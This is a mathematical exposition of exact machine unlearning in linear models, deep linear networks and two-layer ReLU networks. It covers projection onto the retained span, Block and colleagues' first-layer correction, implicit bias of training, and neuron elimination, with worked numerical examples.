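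Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, approximated a deep network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near their pretrained values and derived a one-step formula for forgetting. The approximation is reasonable if fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. The weights that stochastic gradient descent reached did not closely match the formula's predictions, so the formula needed a correction.

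*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the step size and the division of the data into batches do not affect where gradient descent ends, as long as it converges to a perfect fit. The result covers squared error and other losses that reach their minimum at a finite output, but not the logistic loss, where the parameters grow forever and only their direction settles. Other optimizers can reach a different solution. Mirror descent, for example, finds the interpolator closest to the start by a different measure of distance, so a Euclidean projection would not reproduce a model retrained with it.

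Training in stages can break the formula even with plain gradient descent. Yu and colleagues studied staged training for methods that use only the forget set, but the order of the stages matters for the projection as well. Suppose training starts at zero and fits the two examples of the three-parameter problem one after the other, each perfectly, without returning to the earlier one:

- If the example to forget comes first, training passes through (1.5, 1.5, 0) and ends at (2, 1.5, 0). This fits the retained example, and projection gives the correct (2, 0, 0).
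- If the retained example comes first, training passes through (2, 0, 0) and ends at (2.5, 0.5, 0). The later stage has spoiled the fit to the retained example, and projection gives (2.5, 0, 0), which is wrong.

The developer can correct the second result by training on the retained example after projecting. Gradient descent from a point in S_r stays in S_r, so it ends at (2, 0, 0). This also removes the errors left by stopping early, but it requires the retained labels and amounts to retraining from a different starting point.

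### Overlapping and nearly parallel inputs

Sometimes deleting an example should leave the model unchanged. Suppose the example to forget has input (2, 0, 0) and label 4, and the retained example is again (1, 0, 0) with label 2. The forgotten input lies in S_r, so every linear model that fits the retained example outputs 4 on it. Training from zero gives the weights (2, 0, 0) with or without the forgotten example, and the projection leaves them unchanged.

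In general, if a forgotten input is a combination of retained inputs, a linear model that fits the retain set must output the same combination of their labels for that input. Since θ* also fits the forgotten example, the example's label must equal that combination. Anyone who has the retain set and the forgotten input can therefore work out the label, even after the record is deleted.

If the forgotten input is only close to S_r, the change can be very large. For a single forgotten example with input x_f and label y_f, and a model trained from zero, the length of the change is

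‖Δ‖ = |y_f − P(θ*)·x_f| / ‖x_f − P(x_f)‖.

The numerator is the new model's error on the forgotten example, and the denominator is the distance from the forgotten input to the retained span. In the three-parameter example both are 1. If the forgotten input is (1, 0.01, 0) instead, with the label still 3, fitting two nearly identical inputs with different labels requires θ* = (2, 100, 0). Deletion then moves the parameters by 100. The projection is still easy to compute because S_r remains the first axis.

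Retained inputs that are nearly parallel cause numerical problems. For example, suppose the retained inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 10⁻⁷, 0), with labels 2 and 2 + 3·10⁻⁷, and the forgotten input is (0, 0, 1), with label 3. Training on all three gives θ* = (2, 3, 3), and the correct result of deletion is (2, 3, 0).

Suppose an error of 10⁻⁷, about the size of a single-precision rounding error, changes the second retained input to (1, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷). The difference between the two retained inputs now points along (0, 1, 1) instead of (0, 1, 0), so the computed span tilts by 45 degrees. The tilted span happens to contain θ*, so the projection removes nothing. The model still outputs 3 on the forgotten input, but it fits the true retained examples perfectly, so checking the retained loss would not reveal the mistake.

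The method used to compute the projection also affects its accuracy. The closed form for the minimum-norm interpolator requires inverting the matrix XXᵀ of products between inputs. For the two retained inputs just described, all four entries of this matrix round to 1 in single precision, so the rounded matrix has no inverse. A QR decomposition, which builds perpendicular unit vectors directly from the inputs, is more accurate, and higher precision helps further. The developer can also ignore directions in which the retained inputs barely differ. This gives the stable answer (2, 0, 0), but it misses one retained label by 3·10⁻⁷ and so is no longer exact.

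### What the calculation costs

Projecting θ* takes about as much computation as solving the regression again. With m parameters and r retained examples, a QR decomposition of the retained inputs takes on the order of m·r² operations, as does computing the minimum-norm interpolator directly from the retain set. A developer who starts from θ* doesn't need the retained labels but still needs the retained inputs. The developer can reduce the computation by using only some of the retained examples, as Block and colleagues do for deep networks, or by keeping results from the original training.

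*Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* shows how stored results can speed up deletion when there are many more examples than parameters. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020) compute what the retrained model would predict on each deleted input, without retraining, then move the parameters along the deleted inputs until the model makes those predictions. They prove that this projective residual update equals the projection of the exact change onto the span of the deleted inputs. With n examples and m parameters, deleting k examples takes on the order of k²m operations, compared with km² for an exact update and nm² for naive retraining. With 3,000 parameters and one deletion, the method ran more than 3,000 times faster than retraining, not counting the preparation before the deletion request.

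The projective update sacrifices accuracy. When Izzo and colleagues used it to delete 100 typical examples from a model with 1,500 parameters, 88% of the original distance to the retrained parameters remained, compared with 14% for influence functions. When the deleted examples were scaled up a hundredfold, influence functions left 99% of the distance, and the projective update again left 88%.

They also tested whether a method removes a feature that only the deleted examples had. They added an artificial input entry, nonzero only for those examples and perfectly correlated with the label, and measured how much of its weight remained after deletion. On very sparse data with 100 deletions, the projective update removed all the weight and the influence method removed almost none. In an interpolating model, projection onto S_r always removes such a weight completely, because every vector in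 S_r is zero in that entry. The second coordinate of the three-parameter example is such a feature.

The projective residual update would not work in that example, which lies outside the setting it was designed for. The exact change is (0, −1, 0), and its projection onto the deleted input (1, 1, 0) is (−0.5, −0.5, 0). The updated model, (1.5, 0.5, 0), gives the correct output of 2 on the deleted input but outputs 1.5 on the retained one, where it should also output 2. To keep a perfect fit, the change must be orthogonal to the retained inputs, and the deleted inputs alone do not determine which directions are.

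Another obstacle is that methods for models with few parameters usually compute the correction from the model's errors on the deleted examples. In an interpolating model these errors are all zero, and so is the correction. For example, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, multiply the errors by the deleted inputs and rescale the result using a sample of retained inputs. They prove that no method given only the trained model, the forget set and that sample has a better worst-case error, up to a constant factor, but their theory assumes far fewer parameters than examples.

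The formula that Izzo and colleagues build on has the same problem. It gives the retrained model's error on a deleted example as the current error divided by one minus the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the example's own label affects its prediction. When the model interpolates its data without a ridge penalty, the error is 0 and the leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. But the ratio has a limit as a ridge penalty shrinks to zero, and this limit leads to a fast exact update.

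To use it, the developer stores G⁻¹, the inverse of G = XXᵀ, for the full training set. If training started at zero and the inputs are linearly independent, then θ* = Xᵀα with α = G⁻¹y, so α lists how much of each input θ* contains. To delete example f, subtract from α the f-th column of G⁻¹ multiplied by

α_f / (G⁻¹)_ff.

This makes the f-th entry of α zero, so the new parameters have no term for the deleted input. It leaves the outputs on all other examples unchanged, because G times the f-th column of G⁻¹ is zero except in entry f. The new parameters therefore fit the retain set and lie in S_r, so they are the projection of θ*. The multiplier equals the new model's error on the deleted example, which is also the limit of the 0/0 ratio.

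In the three-parameter example, G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and G⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). With the labels 2 and 3, α is (1, 1). The multiplier for removing the second example is 1/1 = 1, so we subtract the second column of G⁻¹, (−1, 1), from α to get (2, 0). The new parameter vector is therefore twice the first input, which is (2, 0, 0), as before.

With a million parameters and 10,000 examples, computing the new parameters this way takes roughly 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 10¹⁴ for a fresh projection. The same idea extends to kernel machines, which replace the products between inputs with another measure of similarity. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (2020) writes the removal of one example as a rank-two change to the similarity matrix, which is simple enough that the developer can update the matrix's inverse without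 recomputing it from scratch. The developer has to update the stored inverse after every deletion anyway, because it also depends on the deleted inputs.

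## Linear networks: minimizing the norm of the effective predictor

In a linear model, each parameter contributes to the output separately. A network multiplies the parameters of different layers together, so two changes that each preserve the fit alone can break it when combined. Linear networks are the simplest models with this problem. They compute the same functions as linear models, so we already know which function deletion should produce, but we still have to find a change to the layers that produces it.

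### Many layers, one predictor

A linear network with L layers passes the input x through L − 1 matrices in turn and then takes a weighted sum of the result:

f(θ, x) = cᵀ A_(L−1) ⋯ A₂ A₁ x.

The parameters θ are all the entries of the matrices A₁, …, A_(L−1) and of the output vector c. The numbers that come out of each matrix are the values of the network's hidden units. An ordinary network would apply a nonlinear function to these values before passing them on, but a linear network passes them on unchanged. All the layers therefore multiply out to a single vector,

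w(θ) = A₁ᵀ A₂ᵀ ⋯ A_(L−1)ᵀ c,

and the output is just w(θ)·x. This vector is the effective linear predictor. Block and colleagues take its length as the complexity measure, R(θ) = ‖w(θ)‖.

A linear network fits the retain set perfectly if and only if its effective predictor does. The target is therefore any network whose effective predictor is the minimum-norm interpolator of D_r. Projecting the trained network's effective predictor w* onto the retained span S_r gives this interpolator, P(w*), as in a linear model.

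The running example is a small network used by Block and colleagues. The inputs e₁, e₂ and e₃ are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The retained example is e₁ and the example to forget is e₂, both with label 1. The network has two layers, so it has only one matrix, A, which is the identity and copies the input into three hidden units. The output vector is c = e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1, 0). The effective predictor is also (1, 1, 0), and it fits both examples. Projecting it onto the multiples of e₁ gives (1, 0, 0), so after deletion the network should output 1 on e₁ and 0 on e₂.

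### How an unrestricted change loses the fit

Suppose both layers of a two-layer network change, A by Δ_A and c by Δ_c. The new output on an input x is

(c + Δ_c)ᵀ(A + Δ_A)x = cᵀAx + [cᵀΔ_A x + Δ_cᵀAx] + Δ_cᵀΔ_A x.

The first term is the old output. The bracket is the first-order effect of the change, and the linearized constraint requires it to be zero for every retained input. In the example, the first entry of Δ_c and the top two entries in the first column of Δ_A must therefore add up to zero. The constraint omits the last term, the product of the two changes, which a linear model does not have. A deeper network has one first-order term for each layer and many products of two or more changes.

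Block and colleagues use the small network to show that a change can satisfy the linearized constraint and still produce the zero predictor. One such change doubles the first layer and sets the output vector to zero, so Δ_A = A and Δ_c = −c. The first-order change in the output is then cᵀAx − cᵀAx, which is zero for every x. But the term neglected by the linearization is −cᵀAx, which cancels the whole output. The new network therefore outputs 0 on everything, including the retained example whose label is 1.

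The relaxed problem minimizes ‖w‖ subject to the linearized constraint. In a linear network with more than one layer, doubling one layer and setting another to zero satisfies that constraint whatever the data, and it makes w zero. Since zero is the smallest possible norm, without a further restriction every solution of the relaxed problem is a network that outputs 0 everywhere. Block and colleagues add a penalty on Δ to exclude these solutions, and the penalty that makes the result exact keeps every layer except the first at its trained values.

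### Changing only the first layer

Let u be the product of the upper layers,

u = A₂ᵀ ⋯ A_(L−1)ᵀ c,

which is c itself when there are two layers. The entries of u are the weights with which the first hidden units affect the output. The output is uᵀA₁x and the effective predictor is A₁ᵀu. If A₁ changes by Δ₁ and u stays fixed, the output changes by uᵀΔ₁x, with nothing left over. The linearized constraint is then the true constraint again.

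The new predictor is w* + Δ₁ᵀu, and the constraint makes Δ₁ᵀu orthogonal to S_r. The part of the trained predictor outside the retained span is p = w* − P(w*). By the same argument as in a linear model, the new predictor has the smallest norm when Δ₁ᵀu = −p.

Many matrices satisfy this equation, because the first layer usually has far more entries than p. To choose among them, measure a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than this norm, so ‖p‖ ≤ ‖Δ₁‖·‖u‖, and any solution has size at least ‖p‖/‖u‖. A lemma of Block and colleagues gives the one solution that attains this bound:

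Δ₁ = −u pᵀ / ‖u‖².

The entry of u pᵀ in row i and column j is uᵢpⱼ, so the correction to each hidden unit's weights is proportional to that unit's influence on the output. We can check the formula by multiplying its transpose by u, which gives −p because the factor uᵀu cancels ‖u‖². If u is zero, the trained predictor is also zero, and there is nothing to remove.

Block and colleagues prove that this change gives exact unlearning for R(θ) = ‖w(θ)‖. Any linear network that fits D_r perfectly has an effective predictor that interpolates D_r, so the norm of that predictor is at least the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator P(w*). The network with the changed first layer fits D_r and has P(w*) as its effective predictor, so no perfect fit has a smaller R. As in the linear case, the original network only has to fit the retained examples.

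In the example, u = (1, 1, 0) and p = e₂, so the change is

Δ_A = −½(e₁ + e₂)e₂ᵀ.

It subtracts ½ from the top two entries in the second column of A, changing that column from (0, 1, 0) to (−½, ½, 0). The effective predictor becomes (1, 0, 0), as required.

Freezing all layers but one makes the linearized constraint exact whichever layer is left free. The reason to free the first is that changing it can produce any predictor, as long as u is not zero. An upper layer is more limited because it only receives the outputs of the layers below it. If only c changes in a two-layer network, every reachable predictor is a combination of the rows of A. That is enough in the example, where setting c to (1, 0, 0) also gives the right predictor. But if every row of A were a multiple of (1, 1, 0), changing c could only rescale the predictor, so it could never produce (1, 0, 0).

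The calculation takes little more computation than in a linear model. The developer multiplies out the upper layers to get u, computes w*, and projects it onto S_r. The projection usually takes most of the computation.

### A smaller change that uses both layers

The lemma's change in the example has size ‖p‖/‖u‖ = 1/√2, or about 0.707. It is the smallest change to the first layer that gives the right predictor, but a change to both layers can be smaller. Suppose the developer

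- lowers the second entry of c by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7,
- lowers A₂₂ by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, and
- lowers A₁₂ by 0.49, from 0 to −0.49.

The first two hidden units now have the values −0.49 and 0.7 on the forgotten input, and the output is −0.49 + 0.7·0.7 = 0. Nothing changes on the retained input. The effective predictor is again (1, 0, 0), but the size of the change is the square root of 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.49², which is about 0.648. The change is smaller because lowering both weights by 0.3 cuts the second hidden unit's contribution to 0.7·0.7 = 0.49, about half of what it was, which leaves less for the third weight to cancel.

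Even this is slightly above the minimum of about 0.627. Finding that minimum requires solving a nonconvex problem, because the constraint multiplies unknowns together, whereas the lemma gives a formula. The difference in size is modest here and does not affect exactness, but it means that "minimal change" refers only to the first layer.

The smaller change also satisfies the linearized constraint, and it keeps the fit even though it alters two layers. Freezing the upper layers is therefore stricter than necessary. The product of changes that the linearization neglects has to be zero on the retained inputs, and freezing the upper layers is a simple way to guarantee that.

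### Weights that survive and cancel

After the lemma's change, the second column of A, which holds the hidden units' values on the forgotten input e₂, is (−½, ½, 0). The output vector gives both nonzero values a weight of 1, so they cancel. The hidden units still respond to e₂ at 71% of the original strength, but the response does not reach the output.

The same happens in general. Take any input z that is orthogonal to all the retained inputs. Before the change its hidden values are A₁z, and afterwards they are

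A₁z − u(uᵀA₁z)/‖u‖².

This is the projection of the old hidden values onto the space orthogonal to u. With a thousand hidden units, the change removes one of the thousand dimensions and leaves the rest of the response unchanged.

The unlearning here is exact only for the function that the network computes. The network's parameters can still depend on the forgotten data, both in the first layer and in the upper layers, which the method does not change. Querying the network does not reveal this dependence, but anyone who has the weights can read the hidden values directly. Later training can also easily upset the cancellation. If it lowers the first entry of c from 1 to 0.8, the output on e₂ rises from 0 to 0.1, so leftover weights of this kind could make it easier for the network to relearn what it had forgotten.

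A hidden response to an input does not by itself prove that the network trained on that input. In the example, the first layer happens to be the identity, so the network also responds internally to e₃, which appears in neither training example. An observer would need to know something about how training began to tell whether a response came from the data or from the starting weights.

### Minimizing the norm of all the parameters

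A stricter complexity measure removes the surviving weights. Let R(θ) = ‖θ‖, the norm of all the layers taken together, whose square is

‖θ‖² = ‖A₁‖² + … + ‖A_(L−1)‖² + ‖c‖².

First fix an effective predictor w and ask how small the layers can be. Since no matrix stretches a vector by more than its Frobenius norm, ‖w‖ is at most the product of the norms of the L layers. The average of L nonnegative numbers is at least their geometric mean, the L-th root of their product. Applied to the squared norms of the layers, this gives

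‖θ‖² ≥ L‖w‖^(2/L).

Equality requires all the layers to have the same norm, ρ = ‖w‖^(1/L). It also requires every matrix to have rank one, meaning that it responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction, and each matrix must respond to the direction that the one before it produces. If ŵ is w divided by its length and v₁, …, v_(L−1) are any vectors of length 1, one for each set of hidden units, the layers are

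A₁ = ρ v₁ŵᵀ, A_ℓ = ρ v_ℓ v_(ℓ−1)ᵀ for the middle layers, and c = ρ v_(L−1).

Multiplying them out gives ρᴸŵ = w, because each vector meets its partner and contributes a factor of 1.

The bound L‖w‖^(2/L) grows with ‖w‖, so among all predictors that fit the retain set, it is smallest for the one with the smallest norm. Minimizing the norm of all the parameters therefore selects the same function as minimizing ‖w‖, namely the minimum-norm interpolator, and also determines the form of the layers. Block and colleagues prove this in their second theorem for linear networks.

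In the example, w is e₁ and ρ is 1. With v₁ = e₁, the new network has A = e₁e₁ᵀ, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top left corner, and c = e₁. No weight connects the forgotten input to anything. The change is larger, with size √3 ≈ 1.732, because two entries of A and one of c go from 1 to 0. The table compares the changes to the example network.

| Change | Effective predictor | Size of the change | Squared norm of all parameters | Hidden values on the forgotten input |
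|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 5 | (0, 1, 0) |
| First layer doubled, output vector set to zero | (0, 0, 0) | 2.236 | 12 | (0, 2, 0) |
| First layer only (the lemma) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.707 | 4.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Output vector only | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Three weights in both layers | (1, 0, 0) | 0.648 | 4.22 | (−0.49, 0.7, 0) |
| Smallest parameter norm, with v₁ = e₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 1.732 | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |

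The vectors v₁, …, v_(L−1) are free, so the solution is not unique. Choosing the solution nearest to the trained network would again leave a trace of the forgotten data in the parameters. In the example, that solution has v₁ = (0.894, 0.447, 0), which reduces the size of the change to about 1.590. But this v₁ gives weight to the second hidden unit only because the second entry of c was 1, and that entry was there to fit the forgotten example. Choosing the vectors at random, or fixing them in advance, avoids this because the resulting network then depends only on the retain set and on choices made without the forgotten data.

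Such a network keeps only the information from θ* that P(w*) contains, and a developer could equally build it from a fresh linear regression on D_r. For linear networks, the theorem therefore offers no real advantage over retraining from scratch. It is useful as a guide to how the full parameter norm behaves when several layers together determine the predictor.

The linearized problem does not find this solution in one step. In the example, minimizing ‖θ* + Δ‖ under only the linearized constraint gives c = (⅔, 0, 0), with ⅔ in the top two entries of A's first column and zeros elsewhere. The output on the retained example drops from 1 to 4/9. However, the step puts every row of the first layer in the retained span, because the gradient of the output on x with respect to that layer is u xᵀ, whose rows are multiples of x. Training on the retained examples adds more multiples of the same inputs,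 so the rows stay in that span. The effective predictor is a combination of these rows, so if training restores a perfect fit, the predictor must be the minimum-norm interpolator. In the example, training in very small steps ends at w = e₁ with a squared norm of about 2.23, close to the minimum of 2. Block and colleagues' algorithm for deep networks alternates between minimizing the norm under the linearized constraint and training on the retained examples.

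For networks with several outputs, the effective predictor is a matrix W, and the smallest parameter norm depends on its singular values, the factors by which W stretches its principal directions. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), crediting Dai and colleagues, gives the smallest ‖θ‖² as L times the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With one output, the only singular value is ‖w‖, and the formula reduces to the one above. With two layers, the smallest ‖θ‖² is proportional to the sum of the singular values, as *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) describes. As the number of layers grows, the sum of powers approaches the number of nonzero singular values.

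This preference for few nonzero singular values does not move the target away from the simple projection if every retained example has a label for every output. Let each column of W be the predictor for one output, and let W₀ be the matrix whose columns are the minimum-norm interpolators. Any other perfect fit is W = W₀ + Z, where Z is nonzero and its columns are orthogonal to S_r. Then WᵀW = W₀ᵀW₀ + ZᵀZ, so every singular value of W is at least as large as the corresponding one of W₀, and at least one is larger. So W₀ has the smallest parameter norm at every depth, and projecting each output's predictor still gives the right function.

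### Whether training ends at the same predictor

For a linear model trained from zero, the minimum-norm target and the retrained model are the same. A linear network can't be trained with all its layers starting at zero, because the gradient for each layer contains the product of the others, so every gradient would be zero.

The first layer decides the outcome. Its loss gradient on an example is a multiple of u xᵀ, so gradient descent never changes the part of the first layer whose rows are orthogonal to all the training inputs. Write B for that part at the start of training. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, show for two-layer networks that a network which reaches a perfect fit ends with the predictor

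w = (minimum-norm interpolator) + Bᵀu,

where u is the product of the upper layers at the end of training. *Features are fate* (2024) uses the same fact for networks of any depth. The second term is what remains of the starting weights, multiplied by whatever the upper layers have become.

A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. Suppose its three input weights start at (0.1, 0.1, 0) and its output weight at 0, and we train on the retained example alone. The effective predictor starts at zero. A linear model starting there would end at the minimum-norm interpolator and output 0 on e₂. In the network, the output weight grows to almost 1 while the second input weight stays at 0.1, so the trained network outputs about 0.1 on e₂, although it was never trained on that input. Min and colleagues make the general point that an initial predictor in the span of the data is not enough in a two-layer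 network.

This also means that the linear model's correction for a nonzero start, which uses the stored starting parameters, no longer works. In a network, the leftover term depends on the value u would have after retraining, which generally has no formula. The lemma's change removes everything outside S_r, including the leftover term, so it produces the minimum-norm predictor. This differs from the retrained predictor by Bᵀu, where B is now defined relative to the retained inputs.

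If the leftover is zero, the two agree. Min and colleagues give exact conditions on the starting weights, but checking these generally requires knowing the training inputs. Starting the first layer at zero and the others at random satisfies the conditions without this check, because B is then zero for every dataset. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) proves that training from such a start converges to the lowest possible loss at any depth, if the network has one output and is trained by gradient flow, an idealization in which the steps are infinitesimally small. A linear network trained this way therefore ends exactly at the minimum-norm interpolator, so deletion by the lemma would give the same function as retraining.

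Most developers start every layer at random, and the known results for that case are approximate. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) scale all the starting weights by a factor α. They prove that if the loss reaches zero, the final predictor tends to the minimum-norm interpolator as α goes to zero, at any depth and for any initial directions. They also give conditions on the starting weights that ensure the loss reaches zero. These conditions hold, for example, when every matrix starts as a multiple of the identity and the output vector starts at zero.

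Making the network wider can also bring the trained predictor closer to the minimum-norm one. Min and colleagues consider two-layer networks with h hidden units and random starting weights of variance 1/h. For large enough h, the distance between the two predictors is, with high probability, at most a constant times 1/√h. The constant grows exponentially as the labels get larger and as the inputs get closer to linearly dependent, so the guarantee may be weak on real data.

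These theorems concern the function, but Marion and Chizat also describe the layers, whose structure resembles the form that minimizes the full parameter norm. If the starting weights are small, every matrix stays close to rank one throughout training and all the layers have nearly equal norms. Once the layers have grown large enough, each layer's output direction also lines up with the next layer's input direction. Their precise result about the final weights assumes that the data determine the predictor uniquely, and they leave the overparameterized case to future work.

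If the network already has this form, the lemma's change leaves much less trace of the deleted data. A trained first layer that is exactly u w*ᵀ/‖u‖² becomes u P(w*)ᵀ/‖u‖², which no longer responds to directions outside S_r, but the upper layers keep their old norms. For the two examples with e₁ and e₂, a two-layer network of this form has ‖c‖² = ‖w*‖ = √2. After deletion, the effective predictor has length 1, but ‖c‖² is still √2. Anyone who knows that training leaves the layers with equal norms can infer that the original predictor had length √2 and, by Pythagoras' theorem, that the deleted part p had length 1. Rescaling the two layers to equal norms removes this trace without changing the function.

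### Where training prefers another predictor

All the results in favor of the minimum-norm predictor assume a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In a diagonal linear network, each layer only multiplies each entry of the input by its own weight, so the entries never mix. Yun and colleagues trained both kinds on one example with input (1, 2) and label 1. With small starting weights, the fully connected network reached a predictor near (0.2, 0.4), which has the smallest Euclidean norm of any that fits the example. The diagonal network reached one near (0, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position of the input, reached one near (0.33, 0.33).

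The implicit bias of diagonal networks is now well understood. In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) derive tight upper and lower bounds on the distance between the trained predictor and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, in terms of the scale of the starting weights. Their experiments suggest that, at realistic starting scales, networks with three or more layers may predict new data better than those with two. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, as the starting weights approach zero, deep diagonal networks and a general class of two-layer ones minimize a modified version of the ℓ1 norm.

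The right choice of R for deletion therefore depends on the architecture, even among networks that can compute exactly the same functions. If (1, 2) is the retained input, projecting a diagonal network's predictor gives (0.2, 0.4), but retraining the network from small weights gives roughly (0, 0.5). On the input (1, 0), the projected predictor outputs 0.2 and the retrained one about 0. Both fit the retained example perfectly, but only the projected one is exact in Block and colleagues' sense for R = ‖w‖.

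Weight decay, which applies a small ridge penalty to all the layers, can favor the target whatever the starting weights, but it does not guarantee that training reaches it. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) shows that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best solution for a deep linear network tends to the perfect fit with the smallest parameter norm. With one output, this is the minimum-norm predictor. According to *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_{2}$-regularized linear DNNs* (2023), however, the penalized loss has several local minima when there are more than two layers. The network with all weights at zero is always one of them, and gradient descent from random starting weights can end at any of them with some probability.

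When a classifier is trained with a logistic-type loss, only the direction of its predictor converges. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that in a fully connected linear network this direction tends to that of the maximum-margin predictor, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points of either class. Convergence can be extremely slow. In Yun and colleagues' experiments on two data points, the predictor still depended strongly on the starting weights after two million steps. A retrained classifier may therefore be some way from its limit, in which case an unlearning method that reaches the limit exactly would not reproduce the retrained classifier.

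Nonlinear hidden units weaken the connection further. The most common kind, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) analyzes a model with two such units on high-dimensional data. From suitable starting weights, gradient descent ends close to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm but can never reach it exactly.

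## Two-layer nonlinear networks: keeping the fit with fewer neurons

Once a nonlinear function stands between the layers, they no longer multiply out to one effective linear predictor, so there is no ‖w‖ to minimize. For networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, Block and colleagues measure complexity by the number of active neurons instead. With h neurons, the output is

f(θ, x) = cᵀφ(Ax) = c₁φ(a₁·x) + … + c_hφ(a_h·x).

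The vector aᵢ is row i of the matrix A and holds the input weights of neuron i. The neuron's output weight is cᵢ, and φ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. A neuron is active if aᵢ and cᵢ are both nonzero, and R(θ) is the number of active neurons.

The number of active neurons limits how complicated the function can be. If the input is a single number, each ReLU neuron adds at most one kink to the graph, so three active neurons give at most four straight pieces. Rescaling a neuron, for example by doubling its input weights and halving its output weight, changes the parameters but not the function or the number of active neurons. Kumar and Haupt (2020), in *Convexifying Sparse Interpolation with Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, had already looked for perfect fits with few neurons, though not to delete data.

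### Why the first layer stays fixed

If both layers may change, the linearized constraint requires for every retained input x that

Σᵢ [Δcᵢ φ(aᵢ·x) + cᵢ φ′(aᵢ·x)(Δaᵢ·x)] = 0,

where φ′ is the slope of φ. This can be badly wrong for large changes. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on x, because aᵢ·x is negative, also has slope zero there. The constraint then allows any change to its input weights, including one that switches the neuron on and spoils the fit. Doubling A and setting c to zero, the change that ruined linear networks, also satisfies the constraint in a ReLU network. It leaves no active neurons at all, so it would be the best possible solution by this measure, and the network would output 0 everywhere.

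Block and colleagues rule this out with a penalty that is infinite whenever A differs from its trained value. If only c changes, the new output is

(c + Δ_c)ᵀφ(Ax) = cᵀφ(Ax) + Δ_cᵀφ(Ax),

with no product of changes left over, so the linearized constraint is the true one. The network has become a linear model whose inputs are the hidden features φ(Ax), the values that the neurons compute from x. In a linear network the proof froze the upper layers and changed the first. That would not work here, because any change to A passes through φ before it reaches the output.

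### Eliminating neurons one at a time

For example, a ReLU network could have four neurons with input weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and output weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. The retained inputs are e₁ and e₂, and the input to forget is e₃. The hidden features of e₁ are (1, 0, 1, 0), so the network outputs 1 + 3 = 4. Those of e₂ are (0, 1, 0, 1), so it outputs 2 + 4 = 6. Those of e₃ are (0, 0, 1, 1), so it outputs 3 + 4 = 7. If the labels are 4, 6 and 7, the network fits all three examples.

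A change to the output weights preserves both retained outputs if it is orthogonal to both retained feature vectors. Its first and third entries must add up to zero, and so must its second and fourth. Every such change is a combination of

(1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1).

These two vectors are in reduced echelon form, so each has a pivot, a position where it has a 1 and the other vector has a 0. The pivots here are the first and second positions. The developer eliminates the neuron at each pivot by multiplying that pivot's vector by minus the neuron's output weight and adding the result to c. The multipliers are −1 and −2, so the developer adds (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 2), which makes the new output weights (0, 0, 4, 6). The two remaining neurons produce the same outputs, 4 and 6, as the original four.

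The general procedure is the same. Let s be the dimension of the span of the retained hidden features. The changes orthogonal to these features form a space of dimension h − s, so there are h − s pivots, and the developer can set the output weight at each one to zero. At most s neurons remain active. The calculation needs the features of the retained examples but not their labels. Block and colleagues omit a factor from the formula for the multipliers in their proof of Lemma 6, but the result still holds because, in reduced echelon form, each multiplier is the negative of the output weight at its pivot.

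Their Lemma 2 shows that changing only the output layer can keep the perfect fit on D_r with at most s active neurons. Theorem 4.4 concerns the relaxed problem, which minimizes the number of active neurons under the linearized constraint with A frozen. This constraint is exact, so every candidate fits D_r. The network from Lemma 2 is one of the candidates, so the solution also has at most s active neurons.

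### A bound on the width, not the minimum

With r retained examples there are only r feature vectors, so s is at most r. Block and colleagues present this as an improvement of one neuron on the best general bound, r + 1, for which they cite Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007), *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*. They also cite Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), who prove in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that some sets of r examples need at least r − 2 ReLU neurons. For example, if the inputs lie on a line and the labels alternate between high and low, the graph must bend at least r − 2 times, and each neuron adds at most one bend.

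However, the bound of r neurons was not really new. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie list earlier proofs that N hidden neurons are enough to fit any N examples, both for sigmoids and for ReLUs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a theorem that a hidden layer of width n can interpolate n + 1 points, under the same assumptions as the universal approximation theorem. Theorem 4.4 adds that the developer doesn't have to find a suitable first layer, because the trained network's features are good enough.

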